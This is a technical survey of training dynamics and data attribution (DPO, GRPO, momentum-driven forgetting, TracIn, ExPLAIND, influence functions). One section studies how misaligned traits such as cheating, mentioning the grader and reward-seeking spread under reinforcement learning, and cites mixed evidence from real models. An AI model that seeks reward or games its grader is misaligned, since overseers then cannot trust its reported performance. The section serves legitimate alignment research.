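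Real answers contain many tokens, and once the two answers differ, their later tokens follow different text. The pushes then affect any given prediction through different values of $K$ and no longer cancel exactly. To first order, one full-strength push up would raise option 2's log-probability by 1.14, and one full-strength push down on option 4 would lower it by 0.33, so four of these downward pushes would outweigh the upward one. A long rejected answer produces hundreds of downward pushes, although $K$ weakens most of them.

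As training succeeds, the push on rejected tokens also grows relative to the push on preferred ones. If a preferred token's probability reaches 0.9, the push on its logit is only 0.1, but if a rejected token's probability falls to 0.01, the push on its logit is still −0.99. DPO multiplies both pushes by a common factor that shrinks as the gap between the answers grows. In the example above, this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.21 (leaving out $\beta$). *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the analysis to models that handle images and text, finds that this reduction is often too weak for "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already avoids. It attributes the problem to the unregulated push from the rejected answer, not to preference training in general.

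As a remedy, Ren proposes fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO starts closer to the case on the right-hand side of the table above, where pushing down option 4 does less damage to the others. Ren and Sutherland call the method simple and effective at improving alignment. The thesis compares it with the standard procedure by asking another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answers are better. A higher win rate shows that the judge prefers the answers, but not that less squeezing is the reason, because the model has also trained on more text.

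Another remedy changes the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Suppose the model's error in one direction is $r$ and the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of ordinary training multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, but each step that pushes the loss up multiplies it by $1 + \eta\lambda$. After ten steps of pushing the loss up, the error is about 58 times as large if $\eta\lambda = 0.5$, but only about 10% larger if $\eta\lambda = 0.01$.

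Sharpness-aware minimisation takes a trial step that makes the objective worse, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position. In a simplified version with a trial step of size $\rho$, the multiplier for a negative push becomes $1 + \eta\lambda(1 - \rho\lambda)$, so the method slows growth mainly in sharp directions. For example, if $\rho\lambda = 0.4$ in the sharp direction, growth there over ten steps falls from a factor of 58 to a factor of 14, while growth in the flat direction barely changes.

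### Complete answers

A language model's answer has a separate prediction for every token, so an update produces a separate push at every position. The log-probabilities at position $m$ of an observed answer change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_m \approx -\eta \sum_{l} A_m\, K_{m,l}\, G_l ,$$

where $l$ runs over the positions in the training answer. The formula works because, during training, the model predicts each token from the actual text before it and not from its own earlier guesses. Small effects add up over a long answer. If each of 100 tokens loses 0.01 in log-probability, the whole answer becomes only 37% as likely.

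Ren and Sutherland use the sequence formula to suggest why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Suppose a model trains on the correct answer "Sydney" to a question about Australia's largest city. The prompt resembles a question about Australia's capital, so $K$ is likely to be large, and the update may also make "Sydney" more likely as an answer to the capital question, where it is wrong. Ren and Sutherland present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it can't explain false statements that came from the training data.

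In work led by Wenlong Deng, Ren extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method often used to train models on mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

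A wrong answer can contain many correct steps. Suppose a valid step appears in one of the correct answers and four of the wrong ones. Ignoring differences in length and context, its total weight is $1.73 - 4 \times 0.58 = -0.58$, so the update makes the step less likely. Through $K$, penalizing a step in a wrong answer can also make a similar step in a correct answer less likely, even if the wording differs.

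Ren and Deng use the term lazy likelihood displacement for when the probability of correct answers rises less than it should, or even falls. They studied it by measuring how a single update changed that probability. Their remedy estimates how strongly each token in a wrong answer affects the correct answers, then weakens the penalty on the tokens that would do the most harm. In tests on mathematics benchmarks with several Qwen2.5 models, the remedy improved each model's average performance.

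### When the model produces its own training data

In supervised training, the model's predictions determine how strongly each example changes the model, but not which examples it sees. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so an update that changes what it writes also changes the examples available for later updates.

If every example in a supervised dataset shows a behaviour that the model produces with probability $p$, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the behaviour's logit is $1 - p$. In reinforcement learning, if the behaviour always earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is $p$, and its gradient with respect to the same logit is $p(1-p)$.

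| Probability of the behaviour | Supervised push | Average push in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When a behaviour has a probability of 1%, the supervised push towards it is 100 times stronger than the push from reinforcement learning, because the model rarely produces the behaviour and so is rarely rewarded for it. Reinforcement learning speeds up as the behaviour becomes more common, at least until its probability reaches 50%.

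The same loop can widen an early difference between two equally good strategies. Suppose strategy A starts at 10% and strategy B at 1%, both always earn the reward, and all other outputs earn nothing. At first, the average update raises A's logit ten times as much as B's. If we follow the average updates in very small steps until 99% of outputs earn the reward, A becomes about 250 times as likely as B, and B falls from 1% to 0.4% even though it always earns the reward.

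Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such patterns as "rich-get-richer dynamics". Because of them, small differences in a model's tendencies just before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal later, which is a reason to study those tendencies. The rewards alone would not explain why A beats B.

A different kind of feedback occurs in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. *Janus-MOPD* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study a student with several teachers. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. Unlike a constant reward, this signal fades as the student approaches the teacher, so the feedback limits itself. But the student learns only from tokens it produces. With only two options, if the teacher gives one a probability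 of 50% and the student gives it 1%, the average push on that option's logit is about 0.05, compared with 0.49 when training directly on the teacher's probabilities.

### Which traits spread

Developers often care more about a general trait than about one answer, such as whether a model cheats or mentions its grader. Suppose a fraction $q$ of outputs show the trait, and an idealised update changes each output's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average. The trait's rate then changes by

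$$\Delta q \approx \epsilon\, q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the update and the bars are average rewards. If the trait appears in 20% of outputs, which earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.6, an update with $\epsilon = 0.5$ raises its rate to 21.6%. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. If a model happens to mention its grader mainly when it is solving a problem carefully, training can make such mentions more common because the careful solutions earn more. In a neural network, updates also spread the trait through $K$ to situations where it never affected the reward.

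Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread during training. The December 2026 work came from Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They want to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread with quantities that researchers can compare and test, and they checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning setups. If a misaligned trait becomes more common, knowing which pressure caused it would let developers change that pressure instead of just training against the trait.

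Under the framework, more varied training tasks should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, for a fixed amount of compute. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking still won even when it was made rarer at the start, as long as the training was varied enough.

To see why, suppose each task environment has its own useful habit with a starting logit of −2, while reward-seeking, which works in every environment, starts at −8. Suppose also that each training step adds 0.01 to the logit of any strategy that works in that step's environment. (This ignores the slower start of rare behaviours.) After 1,000 steps split evenly between two environments, each habit reaches 3 and reward-seeking reaches 2, so the habits are stronger. With ten environments, each habit gets only 100 steps and reaches −1, but reward-seeking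 still reaches 2 because every environment reinforces it.

The argument depends on how readily the model transfers each strategy between environments. If ordinary problem-solving skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, a variety of environments gives reward-seeking no advantage. Evidence from real models is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues found growing reward-seeking in a run of o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not replicate the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

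### Earlier gradients in the current update

The AKG decomposition assumes that an update follows only the current gradient. Most optimisers also use momentum, a running average of past gradients. A common version is

$$m_t = 0.9\, m_{t-1} + 0.1\, g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient and the update moves the parameters against $m_t$. If the stored average in some direction is +1 and the current gradient is −2, the new average is +0.7. The parameters keep moving the way they were going, although the current gradient is twice as strong in the opposite direction. Once the average has built up, the current gradient has 10% of the weight, gradients from the previous 4 updates have 31%, those 5 to 16 updates old have 42%, and older ones have the remaining 17%.

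For plain momentum, the formula for another prediction becomes a sum over past examples:

$$\Delta \log \pi_t(x_o) \approx -\eta\, A_t \sum_{k \ge 0} 0.1 \times 0.9^k\, J_t(x_o)\, J_{t-k}(x_{t-k})^\top G_{t-k} .$$

Each term combines the model's current response to $x_o$ with a push from an earlier version of the model, and that push may no longer help.

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, measured how much this matters when a language model learns a new task and forgets an old one. They first separated two ways of forgetting. If $S$ is the set of possible answers to the old task, the probability of the correct answer $y$ is

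$$p(y) = p(y \mid S)\; p(S) .$$

A model can confuse the old answers with each other, which lowers $p(y \mid S)$, or stop producing any of them, which lowers $p(S)$. Ruscio and colleagues call the second problem leakage. Suppose a film-review classifier gives "positive" 72% and "negative" 18% before learning the new task, and 9% and 1% afterwards. The correct answer, "positive", is one-eighth as likely as before, but its share of the probability on the two old answers has risen from 80% to 90%.

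The team trained three small models, of 135 million to 600 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of film reviews for 600 updates. They then trained the models to classify news topics for 128 updates, keeping the momentum from the first task. They did 18 runs, using three seeds per model and two sets of labels for the new task, one of which shared its answer tokens with the old task.

Leakage increased in all 18 runs, while confusion decreased in 16. In the three Pythia runs with entirely new labels, accuracy on the old task fell to zero when the models could choose any token. When the researchers considered only the old answers, the same models were right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, so they still partly distinguished the old answers even though they no longer produced them.

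The team then replayed 13 of the runs and split each update into a part from the current gradient and a part from momentum. They multiplied the parameter change from each part by the slope of the leakage, as loss change allocation does with the slope of the loss, and added up the results over 128 updates.

| Run | From momentum | From current gradients | Remainder | Actual change in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
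| Pythia, new labels | +4.59 | −0.68 | +0.62 | +4.54 |
| Qwen, new labels | +11.18 | −2.71 | +2.06 | +10.54 |
| Pythia, shared labels | +0.67 | −1.13 | +0.60 | +0.14 |

In all 13 replays, momentum increased leakage and the current gradients reduced it. The increase came mainly from older gradients of the new task, while recent gradients tended to preserve the old answers. Someone who examined only the current batch would therefore often get the direction of the change wrong. First-order estimates can also get the direction wrong. In the last run in the table, the estimated effects of momentum and the current gradients add up to a decrease of 0.46, but leakage rose because the remainder, mostly due to the size of the steps, was a larger increase.

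These sums describe the runs but don't prove that momentum caused the forgetting, so Ruscio and colleagues also erased the stored momentum at certain points, keeping the starting parameters, batch of data and size of the first step the same. The immediate effect on the old task was good or bad depending on when they did this. When they continued training for longer with Adam, the optimiser used in the main runs, erasing the momentum left the old task with a lower loss, mainly because the old answers regained probability. This is good causal evidence that two models with the same parameters and new data can change differently because of their optimisers' histories.

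The result is less certain for larger models and longer runs. The answers were single tokens, and seven of the 13 replays were the first to finish, so they don't represent all the conditions equally. Erasing the momentum also leaves in place Adam's running average of squared gradients, which rescales each parameter's step. Developers therefore have to save the optimiser's state along with the model's parameters to reproduce an update exactly.

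## Adding up a whole training run

A training run can contain hundreds of thousands of updates, so small errors in estimating the effect of each one can add up to a large error. A model with one parameter shows where the error comes from. Let the output be $f = \theta^2$, and let an update move $\theta$ from 1 to 1.5. The output rises from 1 to 2.25, a change of 1.25. The slope is $2\theta$, which equals 2 at the start, so the estimate based on the starting slope is $2 \times 0.5 = 1.00$.

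During the update, the slope rises steadily from 2 to 3, so its average is 2.5, and $2.5 \times 0.5$ gives exactly 1.25. For a real network, researchers approximate this average by measuring the slope at many points between the old and new parameters.

| Where we measure the slope | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| At the start of the update | 1.00 |
| At the end of the update | 1.50 |
| At 10 equally spaced points, beginning at the start | 1.225 |
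| At 100 equally spaced points, beginning at the start | 1.2475 |
| Everywhere (the exact average) | 1.25 |

Loss change allocation reduces the same error by using three points per update, but it divides the change only among parameters. The methods in this section also divide it among training examples.

### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Its ideal version follows the loss on one test example $z'$ through training. Whenever the optimiser uses a training example $z$, that example gets credit for the fall in the test loss:

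$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z')\big] .$$

Suppose the test loss starts at 0.9 and becomes 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.4 as the optimiser uses examples A, B and A again. A's influence is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$ and B's is −0.1, which add up to the total fall of 0.5. Pruthi and colleagues call A a proponent and B an opponent. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts TracIn, which keeps the training set fixed and follows the model over time, with earlier methods that define influence by how the model would change if the training set were different.

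The ideal version is exact but impractical. It requires researchers to choose the test example before training starts, or to save the parameters after every update. It also assumes that each update uses a single example, whereas real updates use a batch. Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide a batch's change in loss among its examples.

They solved the batch problem with a first-order approximation. In an update with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$, each example in the batch gets

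$$\frac{\eta}{b}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) .$$

For the sepsis patient at 90%, this gives the same overestimate as the AKG decomposition, because both use the slope at the start of the update.

To avoid replaying the whole run, the practical version calculates the gradients only at saved checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) .$$

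This assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints, with a constant learning rate. The gradients come from the first checkpoint after the example was used, as in the estimate of 1.50 in the table above. The formula also ignores the order of the examples between checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the order would be different in another run, but it is a disadvantage for explaining the run that took place.

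In a test on handwritten digits, first-order estimates of the change in loss from each update had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. The error in these estimates grows roughly with the square of the learning rate, so they could be less accurate in a run with larger steps.

Using checkpoints loses more information, and the choice of checkpoints matters. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did, because gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. The choice also affected a search for mislabelled photographs, in which an early checkpoint ranked more deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more trucks there.

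That search was the main test of TracIn. The team changed the labels of 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, then ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for two older methods. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but the result is weak evidence about influence between different examples, because when $z$ and $z'$ are the same, the score is the squared length of the gradient, which tends to be large for any example whose label the model gives a low probability.

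### The exact path kernel

The idea of averaging the slope within each update came from research on kernel machines, an older kind of model that makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored training examples. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Domingos proved that a network trained with infinitely small steps can be written in the same form:

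$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i) + b, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_\theta f_{\theta(t)}(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\theta(t)}(x_i)\, dt .$$

Here $b$ is the untrained network's output, and $K$ is the path kernel, which is the neural tangent kernel from the previous section summed along the path the parameters took.

The formula holds whether or not a network forms new representations of its data. The gradients in the kernel depend on the current parameters, so they change as the network learns. Domingos therefore goes too far in arguing that the formula casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations. As he acknowledges, the coefficients $a_i$ also depend on the input $x$, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine.

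Real training takes steps of finite size. Bell, Geyer and colleagues made the result exact for such steps in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023). They noticed that the two gradients need different treatment. The optimiser calculates the training gradient once, at the start of the update, and then moves the parameters in a single jump. The training gradient must therefore stay fixed, while the gradient for the input being explained has to be averaged over the jump. For one update with step size $\varepsilon$,

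$$f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x) - f_{\theta_s}(x) = -\varepsilon \sum_i \left[\int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\, dt\right] \cdot \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_s),$$

where $\theta_s(t)$ moves in a straight line from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$, and $L_i$ is the loss on training example $i$.

This also solves the batch problem that stopped the ideal version of TracIn. Suppose the model is $f = \theta^2$ and a batch of two examples moves $\theta$ from 1 to 1.5, with one example raising $\theta$ by 0.7 and the other lowering it by 0.2. Multiplying each example's change in $\theta$ by the average slope of 2.5 gives shares of +1.75 and −0.50, which add up to the actual change in $f$ of 1.25.

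Bell and colleagues tested the formula on a network that classified handwritten digits. When they used only one point per update, as in earlier work, the reconstructed predictions did not match the network's well. A close match required averaging over many more points per update, and they used up to 200.

The total is exact, but the shares still depend on the choice of path, as they did for changes in the input. Bell and colleagues point out that changing the parameters one at a time would be equally valid and would give the same total. As in the pay example, the shares could differ. A patient's record contains real intermediate inputs that can guide the choice of path, but a network jumps from one set of parameters to the next, with no values in between to serve as a guide. The straight line is a reasonable convention because it treats all the parameters alike.

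### The ExPLAIND theorem

Most large models train with AdamW, an optimiser that combines momentum and weight decay with a separate step size for each parameter, which is smaller if that parameter's recent gradients have been large. Eichin and colleagues extended the exact path kernel to AdamW in ExPLAIND, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. After $N$ updates on $M$ training examples, the prediction is

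$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \bar g_s(x) \cdot \Big( r_s + \sum_{k=1}^{M} u_{s,k} \Big) .$$

The final prediction equals the initial prediction, minus a term for every training example at every update, minus a term for weight decay at every update.

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar g_s(x)$ | $\int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\, dt$ | The average slope of the explained output during update $s$ |
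| $u_{s,k}$ | $\sum_{i \le s} \alpha_{s,i}\, w_{i,k}\, \dfrac{\nabla_\theta L_k(\theta_i)}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}} + \epsilon}$ | Example $k$'s part in update $s$, including the momentum left from earlier batches |
| $r_s$ | $\alpha_s \lambda \theta_s$ | The amount by which weight decay shrank each parameter |

The weight of example $k$ in batch $i$ is $w_{i,k}$, which is zero if the example was not in that batch. The factor $\alpha_{s,i}$ contains the learning rate and makes older gradients count for less. The running average of squared gradients is $\hat v$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay.

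The proof has three steps. First, we connect the parameters before and after an update with a straight line. By the chain rule, the change in the output is the average slope along this line multiplied by the distance the parameters moved. Second, we replace that distance with AdamW's formula for it, which is a sum of past gradients plus weight decay. Each gradient is itself a sum over the examples in a batch, so the change splits by example. Third, we add up the changes over all the updates. Every intermediate prediction cancels, leaving only the first and last. The same argument works for a loss, the difference between two logits, or an activation inside the network.

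### One table, several questions

Multiplying the slope by the step separately for each parameter gives a contribution for every combination of update, parameter, training example and output. An invented model has two weights and is trained on two examples over two updates. Its logit starts at −0.5 and ends at 0.7. In this table, a positive number means the contribution raised the logit.

| | Update 1, weight 1 | Update 1, weight 2 | Update 2, weight 1 | Update 2, weight 2 | Total |
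|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Example B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Weight decay | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

Adding along the rows shows which examples raised the logit, and A contributed more than B. Adding up each update shows when the logit rose, by 0.5 in the first update and 0.7 in the second. Adding up each weight shows where in the model the change took place, with 0.3 coming through weight 1 and 0.9 through weight 2. Keeping two of these dimensions separate can reveal more. For example, B lowered the logit by 0.1 in the first update and raised it by 0.4 in the second, for a total of +0.3.

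Contributions can cancel when researchers add them up over many predictions, so Eichin and colleagues also define an importance score that uses absolute values. The score adds up the contributions to each output before taking the absolute value. In the second update, the +0.2 and −0.1 from the two examples through weight 1 would count as 0.1, not 0.3. A layer can have a low importance score because large contributions from different examples cancelled out.

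Storing the full table for one prediction takes memory proportional to $N \times D \times M \times O$, the product of the numbers of updates, parameters, training examples and outputs. One transformer in the study has 115 outputs and, going by its layer sizes, roughly 100,000 parameters. It trained for 1,939 updates on 4,000 examples, so its full table would contain about 90 trillion numbers.

Researchers can reduce this in two ways. If the question is only about layers, they can add up the training gradients over all the examples before multiplying by the slope, which gives the same answer without a separate entry for each example. They can also leave out some updates, though this makes the account approximate because the omitted updates also contributed. On a small digit classifier, the 60% of updates that changed the held-out loss most were enough to reproduce the model's predictions closely.

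### Checking the arithmetic and the scores

Eichin and colleagues first checked whether the contributions add up to the model's real predictions for three small models. They averaged the slope within each update over 10 or 100 points.

| Model | Decisions matched with 10 points | Decisions matched with 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (cats and dogs) | 99.7% | 100% |
| Image classifier (handwritten digits) | 99.8% | 100% |
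| Transformer (addition modulo 113) | 74.8% | 100% |

The transformer probably needed more points partly because its run was longer. The digit classifier trained for only 20 updates, so errors had less chance to accumulate. The 100% figures show that the implementation is correct and the averages use enough points. They aren't evidence that the shares are meaningful, because any correct path between the same parameters would produce the same total.

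A pruning test comes closer to checking the shares. The team ranked an image classifier's parameters by importance and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, except in the output layer. They compared this with a popular method that removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. With 70% to 99% of the parameters removed, the two methods had similar accuracy, even though the ExPLAIND version wasn't retrained. Its predictions also stayed closer to the original model's at every level of pruning.

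This is good evidence that the scores identify parameters the model needs. Closeness to the original predictions is less impressive than it sounds, because retraining moves a network away from its original behaviour. Removing small weights without retraining would have been a more informative comparison on that measure.

### What the accounts add to the study of grokking

The transformer in the table above shows grokking. It answered nearly all its training sums correctly by about update 800, but its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for most of that time and reached 100% only at update 1,939. Nanda and colleagues had divided this kind of run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup phases. Eichin and colleagues examined which layers changed the predictions at each point.

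During memorisation, the most important layer was the decoder, which turns the network's internal representation into an answer. The attention and linear layers in the middle peaked in importance next, and then the decoder peaked again. The input embedding, which turns each number into a list of activations, became important only after this, and its importance kept growing while that of the other layers declined. In the last phase, the effect of weight decay was at its largest relative to that of the training examples, which fits the earlier account of cleanup.

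Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers first learn a general way of representing sums, and that the embedding and decoder then align with it. If so, the late jump in accuracy involves more than removing memorised answers.

To test the idea, they gave new, randomly initialised networks the attention layer and the first linear layer from the finished model, then trained them as usual. These networks solved new sums within 200 updates and skipped the memorisation phase. Transplanting the attention layer alone had the same effect. Networks given layers from earlier checkpoints also learned quickly, but their final accuracy was slightly lower, which suggests that the representation was still improving at those checkpoints.

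The reverse transplant put the finished model's outer layers into partly trained networks. Replacing the embedding, the second linear layer and the decoder improved accuracy by more than 15%, while other combinations made it worse. The finished outer layers could therefore use a representation that was still incomplete.

The transplants are better causal evidence than the contribution scores, because they involve changing the network and observing the result. They show that the middle layers contain most of what a new network needs to generalise quickly. They don't establish that alignment alone caused the jump in the original run, where weight decay was removing memorised answers at the same time.

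Grouping the same contributions by training example showed how the representation changed. After memorisation, a training sum strongly affected predictions for other sums whose answers differed from its own by regular intervals. The interval was about 2 at first and grew longer as training continued. By the end, a single wave spanning all 113 possible answers described the similarities between predictions far better than any other, with a coefficient of 0.112 compared with 0.008 for the next largest. This agrees with the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, but it came from the effects of training examples rather than an analysis of individual neurons.

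### A language model with 1.7 billion parameters

The largest study was of EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Eichin and colleagues had 37 checkpoints from its first phase of training, but not the parameters after every update or the original batches. At each checkpoint, they drew a new batch of 3,072 text sequences with the same mix of 35 languages and performed one update. They then divided the resulting change in loss on another batch among the model's parameters.

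Each checkpoint took about 15 minutes on one high-end GPU. The average update lowered the loss by 0.000605, and the contributions reproduced this change to within about 0.01%.

| | Before about step 60,000 | After about step 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of layer | Mostly the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately | A growing contribution from the attention layers |
| Depth | First the layers near the input, then those near the output | A growing contribution from middle and lower layers |
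| Weight decay on the output embeddings | Lowered the loss | Raised the loss |

Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first built basic representations and later improved how it used context. The scores are continuous from one checkpoint to the next, which makes the two phases more believable. But the interpretation remains a hypothesis, because it wasn't tested in this model with a transplant or any other intervention.

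The study simulates one additional update at each of 37 checkpoints, so it also doesn't account for the original training run. Together, the simulated updates lower the loss by only about 0.02, whereas a language model's loss usually falls by several units during pretraining. The actual updates between checkpoints could have had different effects, especially in periods of rapid change. Momentum's effect also can't be traced to individual examples, because a saved optimiser state contains only the average of past gradients. In this study, momentum switched between raising and lowering the loss from one checkpoint to the next.

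### Exact shares are not causal effects

An example's share of a prediction can be very different from the effect of removing it. Suppose a batch has two examples whose gradients for some parameter are 3 and 1. On the first update of training, AdamW divides the total gradient by its own size, so the parameter moves by $\alpha \times 4/4 = \alpha$. ExPLAIND attributes three quarters of this movement to the first example. But without that example, the parameter would still move by $\alpha \times 1/1 = \alpha$, because the divisor would also fall from 4 to 1. The shares don't reflect this because ExPLAIND calculates them with the divisor fixed at 4.

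Later updates can also compensate for a missing example. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$. Two identical examples each produce one update with a learning rate of 0.5, so $\theta$ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. The first example's share is 0.5. If we remove it, the remaining example moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5, so the final value falls by only 0.25.

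Both numbers are correct. Pruthi and colleagues argue that removal is the worse measure when a dataset contains copies, because deleting one copy may have almost no effect even if the copies together have a large one. Shares of the actual change avoid this problem. But someone deciding whether to delete an example needs to know what would happen without it.

Even a training example's exact causal effect depends on how we define that effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) with a simple image classifier for which they could calculate the effects accurately. The ranking of training examples changed significantly when they measured the effect on a logit instead of the loss, or when they removed an example instead of giving it more weight. The ranking for a single extra update was almost unrelated to the ranking for fully re-optimising the model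 after a tiny change in an example's weight.

Eichin and colleagues state that their scores are not causal, but they also tested whether the scores could predict the effect of removing training data. They retrained their handwritten-digit classifier on 1,000 random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they added up the scores of the examples in it to get a predicted output, and they measured how well these predictions correlated with those of the retrained models.

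They compared ExPLAIND with TracIn and with TRAK, which approximates a trained network by a linear model and compresses its gradients to save computation. On the digits, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn. TRAK did better than both except when the subsets left out only 0.1% of the data, in which case ExPLAIND did best. All three were nearly useless for predicting what would happen on the images of cats and dogs with half the data removed, where ExPLAIND scored 0.06 and the other two scored 0.05.

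Part of the problem may be that the test measures effects on an average training run, while ExPLAIND describes one particular run. A more suitable test would repeat the original run with the same starting parameters and data order, but leave one example out of a single update. Deng, Hu and colleagues use this comparison in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) to evaluate methods that also estimate how later updates would change without the example.

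## Which training examples mattered at which stage

A training example can help a model learn at one stage and hinder it at another. A single score for the whole run, such as TracIn's, can hide this because the help and harm cancel out. Stagewise data attribution instead measures each example's influence separately at many checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach by adapting the influence function, an older statistical tool.

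### The classical influence function

The influence function estimates how a fully trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $w^*$ be the parameters that minimise the total training loss, $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$, and $\phi$ the output to explain, such as the loss on a test example. Then

$$\mathrm{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*),$$

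where $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss. The gradient on the right gives the example's push on the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns this push into a movement of the minimum, which is smaller where the loss curves more steeply. The gradient on the left turns that movement into a change in the output. If $\phi$ is a loss, a negative influence means the example helps.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which is also its output. Example A has a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and example B has a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. The total loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$, where A's gradient is 1 and $H$ is 2, so A's influence on $\theta$ is −0.5. Giving A 10% more weight should therefore lower $\theta$ to 1.95, which is correct to two decimal places.

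The formula assumes that training has reached a single, stable minimum that moves smoothly as the weights of the examples change. Neural networks usually violate this assumption. If the output were $a + b$ instead of $\theta$, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount would leave every loss unchanged. The minimum would be a line instead of a point, and $H$ would have no inverse. Researchers often add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ to make it invertible, but the result then depends on the constant. A checkpoint from the middle of training also usually isn't at a minimum.

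The formula also doesn't account for the order of the data, because the total loss is the same in any order. Order does matter, for instance, when the small model starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains for two updates, one on each example, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Training | Final $\theta$ | Final $\theta$ without A | Effect of including A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the loss is lowest | 2 | 3 | −1 |
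| A, then B | 1.75 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| B, then A | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

Even the sign of A's effect depends on the order. The classical formula can describe only the fully trained model, and its estimate of −0.5 is half the true effect there because removing an example is a large change. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, 2024) estimated how leaving an example out of a single update of the actual run affects the final model, and found that data from early and late in training had more effect than data from the middle.

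### Influence from nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting $H$ by replacing the single point $w^*$ with a distribution of parameter settings near a checkpoint:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2\Big).$$

Settings with a low training loss are more probable, and the constant $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to the checkpoint. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ over this distribution changes as example $i$ gains weight. If the example's weight is $\beta_i$, its loss enters the exponent as $-\beta_i \ell_i(w)$. Differentiating the average with respect to $\beta_i$ gives

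$$\mathrm{BIF}(i, \phi) = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i \phi] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi).$$

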